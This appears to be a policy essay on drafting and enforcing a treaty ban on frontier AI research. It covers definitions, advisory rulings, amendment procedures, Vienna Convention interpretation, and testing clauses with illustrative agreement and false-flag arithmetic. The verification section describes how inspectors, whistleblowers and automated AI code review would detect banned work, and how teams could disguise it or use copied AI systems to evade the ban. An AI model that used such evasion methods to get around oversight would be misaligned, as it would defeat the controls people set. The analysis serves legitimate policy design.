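Scher speculatively estimates that a ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. This assumes that most people would obey the law and that the work would acquire a social stigma and lose its investors. The estimate also depends on whether people believe that governments will enforce the ban.

The effect on progress could be smaller than the figure suggests, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the speed of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of research effort. At a threefold improvement a year, the computing needed for a given result falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. With a tenth of the effort, progress would run at √0.1 ≈ 0.32 of its present speed, and the same fall would take

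4.2 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 13 years

With a hundredth of the effort, it would take about 42 years. At the upper end of Scher's range, a treaty with a fixed computing limit would need to lower that limit substantially within about a decade.

There are good reasons to expect a large drop in frontier research, which needs salaries, chips and colleagues. A company could not openly raise billions for illegal work. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers, most of whom could find other well-paid jobs. The best reason for doubt is that AI could automate the research. He notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, so a small group that ignored the law could use them to replace many of the researchers who obeyed it. Criminal penalties would also do little to deter scientists whose own government had ordered a secret project.

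The estimate covers only forbidden research. But fear, stigma and nervous investors would also affect similar lawful projects. A ban strong enough to remove 90 per cent of frontier work could also remove a good part of the research on medical models or AI safety if people could not tell which work was banned. Nobody has estimated that loss, which depends much more on the treaty's wording than the drop in forbidden research does.

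### Whether vagueness can deter evasion

Some vagueness may be useful. If a treaty prohibits training runs above an exact number of operations, a company can plan a run at 99 per cent of that number. If the treaty also prohibits attempts to "circumvent" the limit, the company has to worry about how an official will judge the plan, and may stay further below the limit. Tax lawyers know this effect well. Since 2013 Britain has had a general rule against abusive tax schemes, which applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, even if they comply with every specific provision.

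In a 1984 article, the economist John Calfee and the law professor Richard Craswell worked out when uncertainty about a legal standard makes people more careful. If people are only slightly unsure where the line is, a little extra caution greatly reduces their risk, so they tend to take it, and often go further than the law requires. If they have almost no idea where the line is, extra caution hardly changes the risk, so they have less reason to bother and may be less careful than the law requires.

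Experiments suggest that people also interpret vague rules in their own favour. Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman (2009) gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of the same story, all with the same expected punishment. The students were less willing to comply when the law itself was unclear than when the law was clear but enforcement was uncertain. The story was hypothetical and the students risked no punishment, but a company with expensive lawyers and a strong commercial motive seems even more likely to choose the reading that suits it.

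The evidence best supports vague wording where a precise rule already covers most cases, the vague addition applies to a few well-advised people, and the penalty for a wrong guess is a fine or a delay. An anti-circumvention clause for companies that already need a licence to train large models would meet those conditions. It could let officials refuse a training run designed to stay just below the limit, or fine the company. The same clause in a criminal offence that applied to every university would mainly frighten people who never planned to evade the rule, and the tuberculosis researchers' experience suggests that officials might stop their work anyway.

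## Ruling on doubtful cases and testing a draft

However carefully negotiators word a ban, researchers will soon propose projects that nobody foresaw. *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, a scholarly commentary on treaty law, points out that no legal text is free of doubt about its scope. A treaty therefore needs somebody to settle doubtful cases, and its drafters need to estimate how many to expect before governments sign.

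### Asking before starting

Under the MIRI draft agreement, a researcher in doubt would write to the Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body. The division answers questions about what counts as restricted research and sorts that research into controlled and prohibited work. It may also change the definition and move the line between the two categories. The first text on the If Anyone Builds It website gave the division the same powers. The drafters have since narrowed the list of restricted research but left those powers unchanged.

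Hospitals that find a way to train a shared model while exchanging its weights less often can ask the division whether they may continue, but the draft sets no deadline for a reply and provides no appeal. It also doesn't protect them if they rely on a favourable answer that the division later reverses. The draft does set deadlines for governments. If one state raises a concern about another, the second has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.

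Asking could also expose a developer's trade secrets. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues specify that it may not filter or withhold anything. A company that asked whether its unpublished method for cheaper training was legal would be giving the method to the two governments best able to use it. The developers with the most important questions would therefore have the strongest reason not to ask.

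Tax authorities offer a better model. For a fee, the US Internal Revenue Service will tell a taxpayer in writing how it would treat a planned transaction. It normally keeps to its answer if the taxpayer described the facts accurately, and it publishes the rulings with names removed. A research division could do much the same, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. Published rulings would give other scientists examples to compare with their own projects. In the few cases where the details would be dangerous, the division could publish only the outcome.

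ControlAI's published draft of the UK bill has no procedure of this kind. The minister must publish guidance to help suppliers of computing decide when to suspect a customer, but need not publish any to help the customer. A British researcher would have to rely on a lawyer's opinion, and the first binding answer might come from a criminal court.

### Changing the definitions

The British draft leaves changes mostly to the minister. Regulations normally take effect unless either House of Parliament votes against them, which very rarely happens. To add a precursor skill, however, the minister needs both Houses to vote in favour. The drafters seem to have intended the same safeguard for additions to the list that now contains only automated AI research, but the clause refers to the wrong subsection. Read literally, it would let a minister use the easier procedure to add a new field of research,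 which would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A court might correct the mistake, but the drafters should fix it before then.

The six-monthly review of the required precautions centres on a "precautionary assessment", which the minister must lay before Parliament. The assessment must explain how each precaution reduces a particular danger, so a researcher puzzled by a rule could read it to find out what the rule is for. But it covers only the precautions, so the minister could add a skill or a field of research without writing an assessment.

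In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block that approval. The draft does not rule out a second emergency change on the day the first one lapses. The process for routine changes is less clear. Article VIII refers to the process in Article III, but Article III lists the articles whose definitions the technical body may propose to change, and Article VIII is not on the list. This is probably an oversight, because the drafters' notes show that they expected such changes.

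The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for amendments and technical changes. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it. For a technical change to the schedules of chemicals, the convention's executive council makes a recommendation, which stands if no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The conference added the Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June, more than two years after the Salisbury attack.

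That delay did little harm because the convention's general definition already covered the Novichok agents. MIRI's division would have a more serious power, because it could make a lawful experiment illegal by changing its definitions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement gives more protection to governments that disagree. Its members change the export-control lists by consensus, usually once a year, and each then puts the changes into its own law. Any member can therefore block a rule it opposes, but it can also block a correction. Agreement has been harder to reach since Russia, a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and several other members have introduced new controls on their own.

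### Rules that a state never accepted

A country such as Brazil might sign MIRI's treaty because it accepted the list of restricted research, then find a year later that the list had grown. It would have a representative in the Research Controls division, but the draft does not give that representative a vote. Even formal amendments take effect once the members of the Executive Council agree, and at first the only members are the United States and China. Brazil could leave, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips.

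Brazilian scientists would have a stronger complaint, because their own parliament would have made prohibited research a crime and a foreign committee would then decide what the crime covered.

A US federal appeals court faced a similar problem in 2006 with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty lets its members make further decisions about exemptions. The court held that such decisions, made after the United States had ratified the treaty, were not law that American judges could enforce. It noted that ruling otherwise would raise constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body. American courts might treat a change by MIRI's division the same way unless Congress or a federal agency adopted it.

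The drafters can reply that a fixed list would soon be useless. The transformer went from a translation program to the basis of nearly all leading language models within a few years, and many treaties take longer than that to amend. People who wanted to evade the list would also know which methods it had missed. Scher and colleagues see a risk that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions, and they rely on the council's review to prevent it.

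The Montreal Protocol is a model for a compromise. Its members can speed up the reduction of a chemical already on the list, if necessary by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds them all. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which each state can ratify or refuse. An AI treaty could let its technical body clarify the existing categories and adjust their numbers, but require the parties' consent for a new category, such as brain-inspired computing. The 30-day emergency power could apply until the parties decide, though many parliaments could not change their criminal law in that time. Any change that widens the ban should apply only to work done after the change is published, but the draft has no such rule.

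### Reading the treaty when governments disagree

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets rules for resolving a disagreement between two governments over what a clause means. It requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". The context includes the preamble and annexes. The reader must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. The negotiating record can be used only to confirm a reading, or to settle one if the other methods leave the meaning obscure or lead to an absurd result.

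The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. However, *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents to obey treaties, explains that the convention's rules on interpretation are also customary law, which binds all states.

American officials believe the treaty restricts the Chinese training method that saves 15 per cent of the computing. The ordinary meaning of "materially" does not settle the question. The treaty's purpose, to prevent superintelligence, supports the American reading. The paragraph that encourages applied research is part of the context, and might support China's reading if the method came from a medical project. If both governments had knowingly allowed similar savings for years, that practice would help China's case a good deal. Practice was also the best evidence for the narrow reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because the United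 States and the Soviet Union had both followed that reading for about 13 years before the United States announced a broader one.

A Chinese translator could render "materially" with a word closer to "in substance" or one closer to "seriously", and the second would permit more research. If the English and Chinese texts have equal authority, a reader has to find the meaning that best reconciles them.

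These rules tend to favour a broad reading of a ban. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the principle of effectiveness, under which a reader choosing between two meanings should prefer the one that lets the treaty work. Criminal courts often read a ban more narrowly, giving the defendant the benefit of a serious doubt. A British judge could therefore acquit a scientist of doing prohibited research, while other governments reasonably held that Britain had broken the treaty by allowing it. Under the Vienna Convention, Britain could not use its own law as an excuse.

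In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council applies the rules. Its decisions to act require consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of much of this procedure, also encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, but MIRI's article mentions no court.

### What an inspector has to recognise

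An unclear definition also makes a research ban harder to enforce. In a 2025 talk, Scher called verifying such a ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. Scher's paper of June 2026 lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five target the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous knowledge and AI systems from spreading. Many of the 28 work only if a person or a program can tell restricted work from permitted work, and the paper does not settle where that boundary lies.

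In interviews, an inspector asks researchers whether they have done restricted research since the ban began. A scientist who reads the clause more narrowly than the inspector can honestly answer no after doing work the inspector considers restricted. Scher also considers lie detectors but notes that scientists have not established their reliability as screening tools. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag this scientist, who believes the answer is true.

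**Embedded auditors.** Since 1978, American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors, who can compare what they see with a detailed licence. An auditor at an AI company would instead have to decide whether a change to the training code "materially" advanced AI. In the first text, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the auditors came from the treaty's own agency. In the revised text, the United States and China supply them, so two auditors who read a clause differently could start a diplomatic dispute.

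**Whistleblowers.** Scher takes as a model an American financial programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee would know to report a hidden data centre but may not know whether to report a colleague for testing a new optimiser, and a large reward would encourage reports about harmless work.

**Automated code review.** An AI program would read a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Scher's example of a finding is "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". But MIRI's revised article restricts only new algorithms that would make a large difference. A program that followed Scher's example would report a student's new algorithm even if it was slower than the old one.

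Other mechanisms depend less on the wording. Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres, and inspectors can test new models for unexplained gains in ability. These methods can show that something is wrong without first classifying research, but they will usually find it later. Unexplained gains would also only be a reason to investigate further.

### Testing the wording before signature

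Negotiators could find many of these problems before signing by testing the draft on descriptions of real projects. They might collect 200, most of them near the boundary, such as a new design for learning from DNA or a small model that researchers have trained to lie. Some should be historical. For example, a description of residual connections that includes only what their inventors knew in 2015 would show whether readers can apply the clause without having to predict what the research will lead to.

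The negotiators would then decide, without looking at the clause, which of the projects they want to stop. If they can't agree about the DNA model, they disagree about policy, and better wording won't resolve that.

Next, independent readers would classify every project using only the treaty text, without consulting each other. They should include lawyers, machine-learning researchers and future inspectors, working in each of the treaty's languages. Any AI program that will review code should take the same test.

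The first thing to measure is how often the readers agree. Suppose, for illustration, that two readers each call 60 of the 200 projects restricted and give the same answer on 160. That is 80 per cent agreement, but they would often agree even if they were guessing. If each picked 30 per cent of the projects at random, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 per cent. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

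κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These readers scored about halfway between, which is poor for a clause that could send people to prison.

The other two measures compare the readers with the negotiators. Suppose the negotiators wanted to stop 50 of the projects, and one reader judges 60 to be banned, including 40 of those 50. The reader has missed 10 of the 50, or 20 per cent, and wrongly caught 20 of the 150 permitted projects, or about 13 per cent. Drafters need all three measures because a clause that banned all machine learning would produce perfect agreement among readers and no misses, but would also catch every hospital that trained a model.

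Honest readers will not find every loophole. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that drafters anticipate likely legal exploits and address them in the text. To find them, a separate team of lawyers could redescribe the 50 projects that the negotiators want to stop so that they appear legal, without lying. If readers then let through 30 instead of 10, the clause depends too much on how applicants describe their work.

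### When most flags are wrong

Borderline projects are harder to classify than ordinary ones, so testing a draft on them overstates how often inspectors would make mistakes across a whole field. Drafters also need a large random sample of ordinary research. If readers wrongly flag none of 300 harmless projects, the true rate of wrongful flags could still be about 1 per cent. Even a low rate matters, because harmless projects greatly outnumber forbidden ones.

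The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that there are 100,000 AI projects in the world and that 1,000 of them are truly restricted. A screen catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 right flags

99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950 wrong flags

Only 900 of the screen's 5,850 flags are right, or about 15 per cent, even though the screen sounds accurate. Inspectors who followed up every flag would visit more than five harmless projects for each forbidden one. Challenge inspections could not cover so many, since MIRI's draft allows at most 20 a year in each country.

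Drafters could narrow the clause so that the screen wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless projects, but it would then catch only 80 per cent of the restricted ones. Alternatively, they could keep the original clause and have a second reviewer examine each flagged project. Suppose this reviewer upholds 90 per cent of the right flags and clears 90 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Screen (illustrative figures) | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Restricted projects missed |
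|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 100 |
| Narrower clause | 800 | 990 | 45% | 200 |
| Original clause and second review | 810 | 495 | 62% | 190 |
| Narrower clause and second review | 720 | 99 | 88% | 280 |

On these figures, a second review does slightly better than a narrower clause on every measure, but it needs staff. If each review took two working days, reviewing the 5,850 flags would take 11,700 days, or a year's work for about 53 people. Meanwhile, the owners of nearly 5,000 harmless projects would be waiting for an answer, and some would give up.

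The second reviewer also has to make different mistakes from the first. If the screen flagged harmless projects because the clause was ambiguous, a reviewer who read the clause the same way would flag them again. A reviewer who cleared only 20 per cent of the wrong flags would leave 3,960 in place. A second review is therefore most useful when the reviewer has more information, such as the code or an interview with the team.

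Inspectors could also screen fewer projects. Suppose that organisations already known to be high-risk run 10,000 of the projects, including 800 of the restricted ones. If inspectors used the original screen only on those organisations, they would correctly flag 720 projects and wrongly flag 460, so about 61 per cent of the flags would be correct. They would miss 280 restricted projects, including 200 at organisations they did not screen.

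People who think that one missed project could lead to catastrophe may prefer the original clause, despite its 4,950 wrong flags. The test figures cannot settle that choice. Every version would probably catch fewer banned projects in practice than in the test, because a team that means to cheat will disguise its work. If only 15 per cent of flags are right, officials can fairly question a flagged researcher, but they can hardly justify suspending a grant on the basis of a flag.

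Negotiators should keep the test projects after settling the wording. They could attach them to the treaty as an annex, with the agreed answer and a short reason for each. An annex is part of the context under the Vienna rules, so a judge or inspector would have to take the hospital and the DNA model into account when interpreting the word "materially". MIRI's draft already calls for a review conference every three years, and each conference could add the cases that had caused the most trouble since the last one.
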